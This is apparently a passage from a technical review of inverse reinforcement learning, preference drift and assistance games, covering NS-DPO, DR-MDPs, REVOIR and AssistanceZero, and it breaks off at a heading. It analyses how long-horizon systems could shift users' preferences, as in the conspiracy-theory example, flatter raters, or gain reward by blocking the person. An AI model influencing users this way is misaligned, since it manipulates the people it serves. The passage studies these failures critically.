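If designers can't list people's biases, a system might learn them. Shah, Gundotra and colleagues (2019), in *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases*, trained a neural network to act as the planner, the part of the model that turns a reward into behaviour. Since planner and reward can't both be learned from behaviour without further assumptions, they tried two:

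- The system knows the person's reward in some tasks. It learns the planner from those and then uses it to infer rewards in the others.
- The person is close to optimal. The system first trains the planner to imitate an optimal agent, then adjusts planner and reward together to fit the person's behaviour.

Both methods also assume that the person plans the same way in all similar tasks. This suits an assistant that watches someone for a while before helping.

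Shah and colleagues simulated 12 kinds of people, with and without random noise, in 14-by-14 grid worlds. They measured how much true reward a robot earned when it planned with the inferred reward, as a percentage of the maximum. Assuming optimal behaviour gave an average of 67%, and assuming Boltzmann-rationality gave 80%. Learning the person's planner gave about 90% with known rewards and 86% without.

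The neural network was only an approximate planner, which reduced its accuracy. For an optimal person, an exact planner with the correct model scored 98%, against about 87% for learned planners. Shah and colleagues conclude that this loss outweighs the benefit of learning the biases, but their full results are more favourable to learning. The exact planner averaged only 72% over all 12 kinds of people, because its score fell to 9% for people who were Boltzmann-rational. It did well on most of the systematic biases, scoring at least 87% whenever the person's choices contained no random noise. In these tests, a wrong assumption about noise lowered scores far more than a wrong assumption about bias.

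The most striking result concerns prediction. Shah and colleagues also checked how often each method predicted the person's actions after the walls had moved and the rewards had stayed the same. These are the figures for an optimal person:

| Method | Actions predicted correctly | Share of maximum reward earned |
|---|---|---|
| Exact planner | 26% | 98% |
| Learned planner, first trained to be optimal | 64% | 89% |
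| Learned planner, no initial training | 72% | 3% |

The method that predicted best had learned almost nothing useful about what the person wanted. Without the initial training, it could divide the explanation of the person's behaviour arbitrarily between the planner and the reward. The exact planner's low figure is partly an artefact, because several actions are often equally good and a method can pick a different one from the person. But the ordering still supports Christiano's point that predictive accuracy is the wrong guide for separating what a person wants from the mistakes they make.

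### Limiting the mistakes without modelling them

Kim and colleagues' 2026 method only limits how far each person falls short of optimal behaviour, so it doesn't need to describe how people go wrong. They prove that this can succeed where likelihood-based methods fail. Maximising likelihood tends to give high rewards to whatever people do often, including their habitual mistakes. They construct datasets for which their own error bound is as small as desired, while maximum-entropy IRL keeps an error above a fixed size, even with a separate noise level for each person. A method that learns from rankings of the people fails in the same way. They also show that data from imperfect people can be enough to recover the rewards that explain optimal behaviour, even if none of those people comes close to behaving optimally. This requires data from people who share one reward and whose shortcomings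 differ in the right ways, which an assistant with a single user may not have.

The guarantees depend on the limits being true. The time-minded traveller buys the cheap ticket on 60% of trips and so loses an average of 0.6 per trip. If they were price-minded, the same purchases would lose them 0.4. A limit of 0.3 rules out both rewards, so the designer can at least tell that the limit is wrong. A limit of 0.5 leaves only "price-minded", so the assistant is again certain and wrong. A limit of 0.6 or more leaves both rewards, and the assistant will have to ask the traveller because watching more trips won't rule either out.

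## People who learn, change and respond to the system

A model of a person that is accurate in January may be wrong by June, because people change. Suppose a traveller who used to buy tickets for the fastest train now mostly buys cheaper ones. They may have learned that the cheaper train is only ten minutes slower, in which case their goals are the same and they have become better at achieving them. Their rent may have gone up, so they now care more about money. Or the assistant may have recommended cheap tickets for so long that the traveller has come to enjoy getting a bargain.

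The purchases could look the same in all three cases. If the traveller was learning, the old purchases are still evidence about their present reward function, provided the assistant can interpret them. If their rent went up, the old purchases are out of date. If the assistant changed what they want, someone has to decide which reward function should count.

### When the person is still learning

Giles and Chan (2020), in *Accounting for Human Learning when Inferring Human Preferences*, asked what an observer can infer from someone who is still learning how to get what they want. In their simplest example, a person chooses between action A, which usually produces an apple, and action B, which usually produces a banana. With probability ε, the outcomes swap. The observer sees each action and the resulting fruit, and tries to infer which fruit the person prefers.

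Suppose the preferred fruit is worth 1 and the other −1, and β = 1. At ε = 0, a person who already knows how the actions work picks the right action 88% of the time. At ε = 0.5, the action makes no difference, so they choose at random and the observer learns nothing.

A learner starts by valuing both actions at zero, then values each at the average reward it has produced. Suppose the learner tries A and gets an apple. If they prefer apples, they value A at 1 and repeat it with probability 0.73. If they prefer bananas, they value A at −1 and repeat it with probability 0.27. The second choice shifts the odds between these two preferences by a factor of e, or about 2.7, whatever ε is, because the learner is reacting to the fruit they just received.

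At ε = 0.5, this reaction is a response to luck. With more experience, the learner's estimates for both actions settle near zero and the signal fades. The extra information is available only while the person is learning, so a long deployment provides more of it only if the person keeps meeting new situations.

Watching a person who is still learning can also resolve the ambiguity that reward shaping causes. Giles and Chan took a problem with four states and shaped its reward in three ways, giving four candidate rewards. A Boltzmann-rational person who has finished learning behaves identically under all four, so watching one did not show which reward was the true one. When the person was a learner with β = 5, the probability of the true reward rose to 1 within 500 trajectories.

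This can happen with the commuter who has two possible rewards. Suppose they take the local train on the first day and judge it by that leg alone. They value it at 2 under Reward A and 11 under Reward B, and the untried direct train at 0. The probability that they take the direct train on the second day is then 0.12 under Reward A and about 1 in 60,000 under Reward B, so observing that choice would multiply the odds in favour of Reward A by about 7,000. Once the commuter has learned what the onward train is like, the two rewards again predict the same behaviour.

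This inference depends on knowing that the person's estimates start at zero. The effect of shaping cancels out when the person compares two familiar actions, but not when they compare a familiar action with an untried one. An observer who is wrong about the starting estimates could therefore draw the wrong conclusion.

Larger simulations gave mixed results. In a grid world with 25 possible rewards, learners revealed more about their reward than settled people did at β = 2, but less at β = 10. In random problems with three to six states, a single trajectory from a learner usually revealed less than one from a settled person, but 200 trajectories together revealed more. Giles and Chan explain that a settled person's choices keep revealing the same thing, which plan they consider best, while a learner's choices reveal how they respond to many different recent experiences.

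An observer who treats a learner as settled loses nearly all of this. In the grid world, such an observer gave the true reward a probability of 4% at the start and barely more after 181 trajectories. Treating a settled person as a learner worked about as badly. When the observer mistook a learner for a settled person, the early trajectories were the most misleading, which supports the common approach of letting people practise before recording them.

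A rough model of learning did much better than ignoring learning. Giles and Chan varied λ, a parameter that sets whether a learner judges an action by everything that followed it (λ = 1), by one step plus their own estimate of the rest (λ = 0), or by a mix of the two. When the learner's true λ was 0.5, an observer who assumed any value from 0 to 0.8 gave the true reward a probability of at least 20%. Only the most extreme mismatches did as badly as ignoring learning. But all the learners were simulated, the observer knew β, and it remains to be shown that people learn this way.

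*Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* assumes less about how the person learns. It considers a no-regret learner, meaning anyone whose average loss per round shrinks towards zero. An assistant that repeats the person's last action loses at most 1 more in total than the person does, where 1 is the largest possible loss in a single round. If a traveller loses 50 in all while trying out tickets, an assistant that copies their previous purchase loses at most 51. When there are several states, the assistant copies the person's last action in each state, and the excess is at most the number of states.

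The assistant can use this strategy to decide how to act, but not to learn what the person wants. For any method of inferring the reward, there is some no-regret learner for whom the average error never shrinks to zero. For example, once a traveller has settled on the cheap ticket, their choices don't show whether the fast one is slightly worse or far worse for them. The assistant would need to know this if a flexible ticket at an intermediate price went on sale. The reward is easier to infer if the learner converges to Boltzmann-rational choice, because their occasional mistakes remain informative. The paper proves a guarantee for a simple method that picks the reward whose predicted choice frequencies match those observed so far, with the sum of the rewards fixed in advance.

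### When the reward itself drifts

If the traveller's preferences have changed, last year's purchases are outdated evidence, and a better learning model can't fix that. Suppose θ is how much more the traveller values the cheap ticket than the fast one, and each trip gives the assistant a reading of θ with a noise variance of 1. If θ is fixed, the average of all the readings has a typical error of 0.01 after 10,000 trips. If θ instead rises by 0.001 per trip, an assistant that keeps averaging all the readings lags behind by half the total change, so its error grows from 0.5 after 1,000 trips to 5 after 10,000.

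The usual remedy is a forgetting factor ρ, slightly below 1. Each new reading multiplies the weight of every earlier one by ρ. In the long run, this is the same as updating with a constant step size:

θ_new = θ_old + (1 − ρ) × (reading − θ_old)

The random error then has a variance of (1 − ρ)/(1 + ρ), and the estimate lags by the drift per trip times ρ/(1 − ρ). A shorter memory reduces the lag but averages out less of the noise:

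| Forgetting factor ρ | Typical random error | Lag | Combined error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.23 | 0.01 | 0.23 |
| 0.984 | 0.09 | 0.06 | 0.11 |
| 0.99 | 0.07 | 0.10 | 0.12 |
| 0.999 | 0.02 | 1.0 | 1.0 |

With the best factor, about 0.984, the combined error levels off at about 0.11 within a few hundred trips, and running the deployment longer doesn't lower it further. Drift a thousand times slower reduces the lowest achievable error only tenfold.

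An assistant that knew the drift was steady could remove the lag by fitting a sloping line to the readings, but people's wants are unlikely to move in a straight line for years. If θ moves up or down at random by about 0.001 per trip, and the noise is normally distributed, even the best possible method has a typical error of about 0.03.

The discount in Liu and Zhu's streaming algorithm is the reverse of what drift requires, because it gives the earliest actions the most weight. Krishnamurthy and Yin (2021), in *Langevin Dynamics for Adaptive Inverse Reinforcement Learning of Stochastic Gradient Algorithms*, chose a constant step size so that their estimate could follow a changing reward. They analysed a reward that jumps between several versions at random, without the observer knowing when:

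- If the reward changes much more slowly than the algorithm adapts, the algorithm can treat it as fixed.
- If the two are about equally fast, the estimate keeps moving after a target that keeps switching.
- If the reward changes much faster, the algorithm learns the average of the versions, weighted by how much of the time each applies.

Averaging would work poorly for a commuter who wants speed on weekdays and scenery at weekends, because the average describes neither preference. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning using Revealed Preferences and Passive Stochastic Optimization* restates the theorem, which holds in the limit of very small steps and doesn't give the size of the error in practice. The theorem also assumes that the observer sees a learning algorithm's estimates, not a person's choices.

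Son, Bankes and colleagues (2025), in *Right Now, Wrong Then*, applied forgetting to human comparisons too. They adapted direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains a language model on pairs of responses that people have ranked. Their version, NS-DPO, multiplies the loss on each pair by ρ raised to the pair's age. Their proof splits the error, as the table does, into a learning term from limited data and a tracking term from drift.

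They don't assume any pattern of drift, only a known limit B on how far the true parameters move in total. With n comparisons spread over T periods and d parameters, they set ρ = 1 − √(B/(dT)). The final policy's shortfall, measured by people's current preferences, is then at most of order

d √B / n^(1/4)

If preferences change once and then stay fixed, B is constant and the bound shrinks, although halving it takes 16 times the data. If preferences keep drifting at a steady rate, B and n both grow in proportion to T, so the bound gets larger over time and no longer guarantees anything.

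Son and colleagues created artificial drift in experiments with the language model Llama 2. In one test, the preferred answers to questions about global issues gradually shifted from those of people in the United States to those of people in Germany, Japan or Brazil. NS-DPO ranked more than 60% of test pairs correctly, compared with about 55% for methods that ignored time. When preferences changed suddenly and late, so that most of the data were out of date, the gap reached 20 percentage points. With no drift, NS-DPO did as well as ordinary DPO.

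These results show that forgetting works when drift occurs and the factor is suitable. But in one set of experiments, Son and colleagues calculated ρ from the date of the change, which an assistant wouldn't know. The drift in the experiments also came from blending two countries' answers or switching between automatic scorers, not from people changing their minds.

The right factor may also differ between parts of the reward. *Constructive Alignment* reviews evidence that hunger and scarcity alter what people want from moment to moment, while goals shift over a lifetime and societies' values change as new generations replace older ones. An assistant with a memory of 60 trips could follow a gradual change in someone's budget, but it would average over their moods and relearn their lasting values from scratch every few months.

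Old data can also become relevant again. In *In-Context Reinforcement Learning under Non-Stationarity*, Run and Ding (2026) survey systems that adapt by consulting a record of past interactions while their parameters stay fixed. They point out that an old record can mislead after a change and become useful when earlier conditions return. If a traveller is careful about prices every January, after paying for Christmas, an assistant would do better to store last January's estimate than to give it less and less weight. It would then have to recognise from a few purchases, or from the date, that January's preferences were back.

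Allowing the reward to change makes it harder to identify. If every trip can have its own reward function, some set of reward functions will perfectly explain any sequence of purchases, including mistaken ones. *Efficient Reward Identification In Max Entropy Reinforcement Learning* narrows the possibilities by assuming that the reward switches as seldom as possible, or that its successive versions depend on the same few features. The first assumption suits a traveller who changes jobs and the second suits one whose priorities shift gradually, but an assistant would have to choose between them before seeing the change.

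### When the system changes what people want

So far, the assistant has only been trying to keep up. Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, model an assistant whose own actions alter the person's reward function. Their dynamic-reward Markov decision process (DR-MDP) has five parts:

- a set of states s of the world;
- a set of cognitive states θ, covering whatever affects the person's judgements, such as their preferences, beliefs and emotions;
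- a set of actions a that the system can take;
- transition probabilities P(s′, θ′ | s, θ, a), so an action can change the person as well as the world;
- a reward function R_θ for each cognitive state.

In one example, a system can show Bob conspiracy theories or do nothing. In his natural state, Bob rates being shown them at −100. Once he has seen them, he becomes a conspiracy theorist and rates being shown them at +100. Doing nothing returns him to his natural state.

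If the system maximises the total of the ratings Bob gives at each step, and doing nothing counts as 0, then showing him conspiracy theories at every step earns −100 at the first step and +100 at each later one. The total is 0 after two steps, 100 after three and 800 after ten. Any system that plans more than two steps ahead will therefore convert him, even though he originally wanted it never to do so.

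Bob's cognitive state can be treated as part of the world, which makes the problem an ordinary MDP with a larger state. The best plan can then be computed once someone has specified whose ratings to add up, but this doesn't settle whose ratings should count. Bob's original reward function favours never showing him conspiracy theories, and his later one favours always showing them. We can't choose between the two from the numbers alone, because the same numbers could describe a different situation. If the system were a music teacher and Bob a pupil who hated practising until he could play, most people would want the later Bob to have a say.

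Carroll and colleagues compare eight objectives for such a system:

| Objective | Whose judgement counts at each step | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Real-time reward | The person as they are at that step | Rewards making people easier to please |
| Final reward | The person as they are at the end | Ignores every earlier objection, so converting Bob pays even in one step |
| Initial reward | The person as they were at the start | Can hold people to wants they would have outgrown |
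| Natural-shifts reward | The person as they would have become without the system | Gives up on helping people change for the better, and can still influence them |
| Constrained real-time reward | The person at that step, but the system may not alter how their wants evolve | Often permits nothing except inaction |
| Myopic reward | The person at that step, with no regard for later steps | Less capable, and still allows influence that pays at once |
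| Privileged reward | One reward function that the designers consider correct | Someone has to choose it, and pursuing it can change the person anyway |
| ParetoUD | Every reward function the person could come to have | Often permits nothing except inaction |

ParetoUD, one of two objectives that Carroll and colleagues propose, requires every possible version of the person to consider the system's policy at least as good as doing nothing. Among the policies that pass, it picks one that can't be improved for one version without making another worse off. A tutor could pass this test if the pupil would welcome the lessons both before and after them, but in Bob's case only doing nothing passes.

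The initial-reward objective is less safe than it seems. A system that pursues it gains nothing by changing the person's reward function, because it ignores later versions, but it can still cause such a change as a side effect. Carroll and colleagues show this with an example adapted from the philosopher Derek Parfit. Derek's greatest ambition is to be a poet, but if he became one he would hate it. A system that serves his initial reward pushes him into poetry and keeps him there, although by then he rates every step at −10.

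Several of these objectives resemble those used to train current systems. Training a recommender to maximise clicks over time is close to real-time reward, since users judge each item as they see it. Training a language model on people's ratings of finished responses is closer to final reward, because the response can affect the rater before they judge it, for example by flattering them.

An assistant that relearns the reward after every action still has this problem if it treats its latest estimate as fixed when it plans. It will serve the person's current preferences, including any it helped to create. Carroll and colleagues make this point about periodic retraining. After Bob has converted, he will ask for more conspiracy theories, and a newly trained reward model will accurately reflect that preference. *AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms* (2026) makes a related criticism of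 personalised assistants, which target the currently inferred preferences and so fail to allow for change in the user or in society.

### How far ahead the system looks

The assistant's planning horizon also matters, and it is separate from the person's horizon and the deployment length. Carroll and colleagues proved that if people's wants can change only once, and the change raises the average real-time reward the system can earn in the long run, a system that looks far enough ahead will cause the change. Suppose an assistant can earn a reward of 2 per trip by pleasing a price-minded traveller, but only 1.6 by pleasing a time-minded one, because fast tickets sometimes sell out. If making a time-minded traveller price-minded loses the assistant 4 in reward through irritation, the extra 0.4 per trip makes up for the loss after ten trips.

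This suggests having the assistant optimise over a short horizon, which removes some kinds of influence but leaves others. Clickbait gets an immediate click but later erodes users' trust in the site, so a system that ignores later effects will always choose it. A longer horizon would take the lost trust into account. Carroll and colleagues conclude that no horizon is safe in general and that designers must weigh the risks in each domain.

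### Whether a better objective exists

Carroll and colleagues' examples are all tiny and invented. They prove that each objective can fail, but they don't show how often this happens with real people. In the examples, the system also already knows every possible reward function and how each action changes the person. An assistant that has to infer this from behaviour is in a worse position, and more accurate inference wouldn't remove the difficulty, because the objectives can fail even with full knowledge.

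Carroll and colleagues are still cautiously optimistic, since people manage to help friends whose wants change without any theory of which wants count. It also helps that people have views about how they would like to change. Carroll and colleagues imagine Alice, who asks her assistant to refuse any later request for unhealthy food and then asks it for fast food. Her first request is partly a preference about which of her future preferences to obey. A DR-MDP can't represent such preferences directly, so they suggest extending it to let a reward function also score changes from one reward function to another. That would represent both of Alice's requests more faithfully but wouldn't determine which one the assistant should follow.

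*Constructive Alignment* argues that a system which structures someone's choices can't be neutral, so designers should govern its influence. Schools and public-health campaigns deliberately shape what people want. The paper would allow only changes that remain coherent, that people endorse on reflection, that rest on sound beliefs, that stay within limits on manipulation, and that leave people more capable. These criteria rule out more than counting satisfied wants would. But the converted Bob might sincerely endorse his new outlook, so someone would still have to judge whether his beliefs were sound and whether the system had manipulated him.

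### When the behaviour is partly the system's own doing

Influence also undermines the evidence an assistant learns from. *Constructive Alignment* cites research in which people came to like an option more after choosing it, mostly when their initial preference was weak or uncertain. Suppose a traveller has no preference between cheap and fast tickets, so θ = 0, and each recommendation moves θ by 0.01 towards the recommended ticket. An assistant that starts out slightly favouring the view that the traveller is price-minded recommends the cheap ticket every time. After 100 trips, θ is 1 and the traveller buys the cheap ticket 73% of the time. If the assistant had slightly favoured the opposite view, θ would be −1 and the traveller would buy the fast ticket 73% of the time.

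Either way, the assistant's guess has come true. A test on later purchases would confirm it, but those purchases would not show that the traveller could as easily have made different choices.

Carroll and colleagues define influence relative to the natural reward evolution, meaning how the person's reward function would have changed if the system had done nothing. The assistant's record covers only the time when it was making recommendations. If a traveller's share of cheap tickets rises from 27% to 73% over a year, the record can't show how much of the rise came from a change in their rent, from what they learned about the trains, or from the assistant. Another year of the same recommendations would make the figures more precise but wouldn't separate the causes.

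Forgetting makes this worse. With a factor of 0.99, purchases from before the assistant arrived have less than 1% of the total weight after 500 trips. Those are the only purchases the assistant can't have affected, so forgetting keeps its estimate current but also discards its best record of what the traveller wanted beforehand. Storing an early estimate separately would preserve that record, but it wouldn't show how the traveller's preferences would have changed without the assistant.

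A comparison group can help. If similar travellers without the assistant went from 27% to 40% over the same year, then about 33 of the 46 percentage points are due to the assistant on average. This doesn't show the effect on any one traveller, who may have changed because their rent doubled. The comparison also requires defining what it means for the system to do nothing, which Carroll and colleagues admit is hard in practice. A booking site has to list its tickets in some order, and the order it shows the comparison group may shape what those travellers come to want.

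## Assistants that infer and act at the same time

What an assistant recommends changes the behaviour it learns from, and what it learns should change what it recommends. An assistance game models both together. A human and an assistant act in the same environment and earn the same reward, but only the human knows the reward function. Laidlaw, Bronstein and colleagues (2025), in *AssistanceZero*, define the game by:

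- a set of states s;
- a set of actions a_H for the human and a set a_R for the assistant;
- a set of possible reward parameters θ, one of which chance picks at the start and only the human sees;
- a shared reward R(s, a_H, a_R; θ);
- transition probabilities P(s′ | s, a_H, a_R) and a discount factor γ.

The human and the assistant both try to maximise the expected sum of discounted rewards. The human's policy can depend on the reward parameters θ, while the assistant's can depend only on the states and actions so far. Hadfield-Menell calls the basic case cooperative inverse reinforcement learning. Unlike in ordinary IRL, the human may behave differently when an assistant is learning from them.

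### The reward as a hidden state

If we fix the human's policy, the human becomes part of the assistant's environment. The game is then a partially observable Markov decision process (POMDP), a decision problem in which part of the state, here θ, is hidden. The assistant updates its belief about θ by Bayes' rule after each human action, and the best policy depends on the past only through this belief and the visible state. An assistant that solved the POMDP would gather information exactly when it expected to gain more reward from better later actions than it gave up by gathering the information.

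Take the assistant that is 60% sure its traveller is price-minded. The right ticket is worth 2, the wrong one 1 and a flexible ticket 1.8 to either kind of traveller. With some invented costs, its options for one trip are:

| Option | Expected reward |
|---|---|
| Buy the fast ticket | 1.4 |
| Buy the cheap ticket | 1.6 |
| Buy the flexible ticket | 1.8 |
| Hold both seats, for 0.15, until the traveller mentions what matters | 1.85 |
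| Ask first, at a cost of 0.1 | 1.9 |
| Buy the cheap ticket and exchange it, for 0.2, if the traveller objects | 1.92 |

Asking carries a penalty of 0.1 every time, whereas the assistant incurs the penalty for an exchange only 40% of the time. If the exchange penalty were 0.3, asking would be better.

Whether a question is worth asking also depends on how long the deployment lasts. Suppose asking a question reduces the reward by 1 and the only alternative is to buy the flexible ticket. For a single trip, the answer adds only 0.2 to the reward, so asking isn't worthwhile. If the traveller's reward function stays the same for 100 trips, the answer adds 20 in total.

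*Formalizing the Problem of Side Effect Regularization* (2022) isolates the value of waiting by using an assistance game in which the assistant can learn nothing about the reward until a certain time, when the human reveals it completely. Until then, the best policy balances expected reward against keeping the ability to serve many possible reward functions later, which an action such as buying a non-refundable ticket would reduce.

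Exact solutions are feasible only for small problems. With two possible human actions and three assistant actions per trip, there are about 60 million possible histories after ten trips. Planning is still easy for the ticket assistant because its belief is a single number and many histories lead to the same belief. With 25 unknown weights, the belief is a probability distribution over a 25-dimensional space, and the assistant has to plan for every belief it might reach. Christos Papadimitriou and John Tsitsiklis showed in 1987 that POMDPs are intractable in general, even with a limited planning horizon.

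More realistic models of people give the assistant more to infer. *More Than Irrational* (2025) includes the person's changing and possibly biased beliefs, and finds that standard planning algorithms often perform poorly on the resulting problem. *Flexible Agent Alignment with Goal Inference from Open-Ended Dialog* (2025) extends the assistance game to goals that nobody listed in advance, which the assistant must infer from conversation.

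### Looking one question ahead

An assistant can still act sensibly without solving the whole problem. Nguyen-Hien, Teh and colleagues (2026), in *Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning*, present an algorithm called REVOIR for assistants built on language models. At each turn:

1. A language model proposes several descriptions of what the user may want and scores how well each fits the conversation. The scored list serves as the belief.
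2. The algorithm drafts questions, simulates the answers that users with different wants would give, and estimates how well it could act after each answer.
3. It subtracts the cost of asking and answering. It asks only if the result is better than acting at once.

If the user can correct mistakes, the value of acting at once includes what a correction would reveal.

Many other methods choose the question that most reduces uncertainty. Such a method might ask a traveller how much they care about wifi even if every train has it. REVOIR would assign that question no value, because no answer would change the ticket it buys.

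In simulated household tasks, users had hidden preferences, such as non-dairy milk. Given examples of other users, REVOIR satisfied 56% of preferences for users unlike those in the examples, compared with 44% for a model fine-tuned to ask questions, and it asked about a fifth as many questions. It also did about six percentage points better than an assistant that always asked. In a question-answering test, REVOIR was the only method that needed fewer questions and corrections in total when users could correct its answers. Language models that simply reasoned for longer tended to ask fewer questions, even when asking would have helped.

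Language models played the users in these tests, so the results don't show how real people would answer. REVOIR also looks only one exchange ahead, so it would undervalue the question that loses 1 now and gains 0.2 on each of the next 100 trips.

### A building game with 10⁴⁰⁰ goals

Laidlaw and colleagues built an assistance game in the video game Minecraft with more than 10⁴⁰⁰ possible goals, whereas earlier assistance games had fewer than 20. An assistant helps a person build a house on an 11 × 10 × 10 grid, where each location holds one of ten block types, including air. Only the person can see the plan of the finished house. Both players gain 1 point for each correct placement or removal of a block and lose 1 for each wrong one. Some help, such as digging out the foundation, requires little knowledge of the plan, but adding the final decorations requires a lot.

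Laidlaw and colleagues first trained the assistant with proximal policy optimisation (PPO), a standard reinforcement learning algorithm that tries actions and repeats the ones that earn more reward than expected. The assistant learned to do almost nothing. The shared reward is a noisy signal of whether the assistant helped, because it also depends on the human's actions. Even a sensible guess about the human's plan is sometimes wrong. Early in training, the clearest pattern in the rewards was that placing or breaking blocks usually lost points.

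Extra training on which block belongs where helped a little, as did rewarding the assistant only for its own blocks. Laidlaw and colleagues warn that the second change could be dangerous, because the assistant might then gain by stopping the person from building.

Their own algorithm, AssistanceZero, separates predicting the goal from choosing what to do. It extends AlphaZero, a program that mastered Go and chess by combining a neural network with tree search. The network reads the history of the game and produces four outputs:

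- a probability for each action the assistant could take;
- the total reward it expects from this point on;
- the probability of each block type at each location in the finished house;
- a probability for each action the person might take next.

AlphaZero needs only the first two, because the rules of chess determine what a move does and who has won. An assistant has no such rules for what the person will do next or which blocks are correct, so AssistanceZero predicts both.

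The tree search uses the predictions to simulate possible futures:

1. It picks an assistant action, favouring those that have scored well so far, that the network rates highly, or that it has rarely tried.
2. It draws a human action from the network's prediction.
3. It estimates the reward by averaging over the predicted house.
4. It repeats these steps until it reaches a new situation, where the network estimates the remaining reward.
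5. It uses the total to update the scores of the actions that led there.

During training, the assistant runs 100 simulations before each move and favours the actions it tried most often in them. The network then learns to imitate the search's choices and to predict the rewards, the human's actions and the true house, which the training program has access to.

This replaces the exact belief with a learned approximation. The network outputs about 11,000 probabilities, one for each block type at each location, instead of 10⁴⁰⁰. Separate probabilities can't represent a belief such as "the walls are either all brick or all stone", but the network revises them after every action. If the person places one brick, the network can raise the probability of brick everywhere else in the walls.

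The table shows averages over 1,000 houses that the assistants had not seen in training, with the same simulated person each time.

| Assistant | House completed | Blocks the person placed or broke | Share of the house built by the assistant |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 70.8% | 200 | – |
| PPO, basic version | 71.6% | 203 | 0% |
| PPO, best modified version | 74.1% | 191 | 7% |
| AssistanceZero | 79.8% | 158 | 27% |

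Turning off the tree search after training made no difference to these results, so the assistant can run on the network alone, and nearly all the planning computation happens during training. Laidlaw and colleagues' settings imply about 8 million steps of play during training, each with 100 simulations. A real person taking one action per second would need about 95 days without a break to play that many steps, so the method depends on simulated people.

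### Which simulated person to train with

Laidlaw and colleagues compared eight models of human behaviour. Two learned to build by maximising reward. Three imitated recorded play. The other three used piKL, which searches for actions that earn reward but favours those that are likely under an imitation model. The recordings came from five people who built 18 houses, nine alone and nine with an experienced player as assistant.

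The next table compares four of the models with real players building alone. Prediction error is the average negative log probability that the model gave to the players' actions.

| Human model | Prediction error | House completed after 10 minutes |
|---|---|---|
| PPO | 12.23 | 99% |
| AlphaZero | 6.85 | 100% |
| Imitation | 1.89 | 41% |
| piKL | 1.98 | 75% |
| Real people | – | 80% |

The PPO model approximates Boltzmann-rationality, the assumption behind much of IRL. It built much faster than people do, and it typically assigned their real actions a probability tens of thousands of times lower than piKL did. The imitation model predicted single actions best, but its small errors added up over an episode, so it built more slowly than real players.

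Laidlaw and colleagues also trained an assistant with each of the eight human models, then tested each assistant with all eight. Assistants trained with the two reward-maximising models did worst, and those trained with piKL did best overall. These results agree with the error bounds for a wrong human model, because training with a model closer to real behaviour led to better help. However, the tests measured how well the assistants helped, not how accurately they inferred a reward.

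### What people thought of it

Sixteen people then each built the same house five times. The first build was for practice. They did the other four in varying order: alone, with AssistanceZero trained on piKL, with an assistant trained by imitation, and with an expert human. They didn't know which assistant they had.

Participants rated AssistanceZero's helpfulness 3.1 on average on a scale from 1 to 5, compared with 1.7 for the imitation assistant and 4.0 for the expert. They also placed and broke significantly fewer blocks with AssistanceZero than alone. Several liked how it learned from corrections, such as when it built the walls too high and removed the rest of the extra blocks after the person broke one or two.

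The imitation assistant was a weak baseline because it had learned how to assist from only nine episodes of an expert's play, although it had learned general building from 10,000 simulated episodes. AssistanceZero was trained to assist over millions of steps. The study therefore shows that training in a simulated game can produce useful help for real people from very little human data, but not that imitation would fail with more examples.

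Each episode also has one fixed goal and lasts at most 1,500 steps. The players had a finished plan in front of them, so they didn't have to decide what they wanted or change their minds. An assistant that works with someone for a year faces a long series of tasks and has to work out what carries over from one to the next.

### Theory for repeated play

*Provably Optimal Learning Algorithms for Assistance Games* (Ananthakrishnan, Bedaywi and colleagues, 2026) studies long series of interactions. In each of T rounds, the human has a preference, which may differ from the previous round's, and takes an action. The assistant sees the action but not the preference, and responds. Both then receive a reward between 0 and 1, which the assistant observes.

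Suppose a commuter's app has two buttons with no fixed meaning. There are six kinds of day, and the assistant can book one of three trips. Trip A suits days of kinds 1, 2 and 3, trip B suits 4, 5 and 6, and trip C suits 2, 3, 4 and 5. A joint policy says which button the commuter presses on each kind of day and which trip the assistant books for each button. The best policy uses trips A and B, which together suit every kind of day. If the commuter and assistant started with trip C because it suits the most kinds of day, their second button could add only one more kind.

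Ananthakrishnan and colleagues measure performance by assistance regret:

α × (total reward of the best fixed joint policy) − (total reward obtained)

Here α is 1 − 1/e, or about 0.63, so low regret means earning nearly 63% or more of what the best joint policy would have earned. If that policy averages 0.9 per round, the guaranteed average approaches 0.57.

Choosing trips to suit as many days as possible is a maximum coverage problem. Uriel Feige proved in 1998 that guaranteeing more than a 1 − 1/e share of the best coverage is NP-hard. Ananthakrishnan and colleagues show how to turn any coverage problem into an assistance game, so no efficient algorithm can guarantee a larger share with regret that grows more slowly than T, unless RP = NP. RP = NP would mean that fast randomised algorithms could solve every problem whose solutions are quick to check, which few computer scientists believe.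 The result applies to the worst case as games get larger. The two-button app has only 576 joint policies, so a computer could try them all.

In the algorithms that achieve the 63%, the human's side works out a good joint policy from past preferences, follows its half of that policy and rarely changes it. The assistant runs a separate learner for each human action, which finds the most rewarding response and adapts when that response stops working. The regret grows like T^(3/4), ignoring logarithmic factors. If the two agree beforehand on a code for announcing a new policy, the regret grows like √T, the best possible rate.

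Over 10,000 rounds, T^(3/4) is 1,000 and √T is 100. But the full bounds also grow with the number of actions. If each player has ten actions, the T^(3/4) bound exceeds the largest possible total reward until about 100 million rounds, even ignoring logarithmic factors.

The assistant in this theory observes the reward after every round, so it only has to learn which response to each button yields the most reward, without inferring what the human wants. A real assistant might see a rating or a complaint, but it can't observe how much a trip was worth to the commuter. The regret limits for repeated choices from menus, by contrast, required only the person's picks. The theory also assumes the human follows a prescribed algorithm, which people using an app are unlikely to do.

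Preferences may change from round to round, but not in response to what the players do. This allows for a traveller whose rent goes up, but not for one who comes to enjoy bargains because the assistant keeps recommending them. Ananthakrishnan and colleagues prove that some such restriction is necessary. Suppose the human has one of three preferences and only two buttons with which to tell the assistant which one it is. A fixed code can convey two of the three, so the best code in hindsight is right in at least two-thirds of rounds. An opponent who sees past play can always choose a preference that the players have at most an even chance of conveying. Over T rounds, the players are therefore right at least T/6 fewer times on average than the best code, or 100 fewer times in 600 rounds.

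With five preferences and four buttons, the players would not reach even 63% of the best code's total. But people's preferences don't shift to defeat their assistants, so the proof doesn't rule out low regret under milder kinds of influence.

In these games, each preference lasts for one exchange, and then the task ends. Ananthakrishnan and colleagues leave long interactions under a single fixed preference as a question for future work. AssistanceZero handles a long task with one goal, but without a proof and only for one house at a time. Neither the games nor AssistanceZero covers an assistant that serves a person's lasting preferences through a long series of connected tasks.

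### When the person plays along

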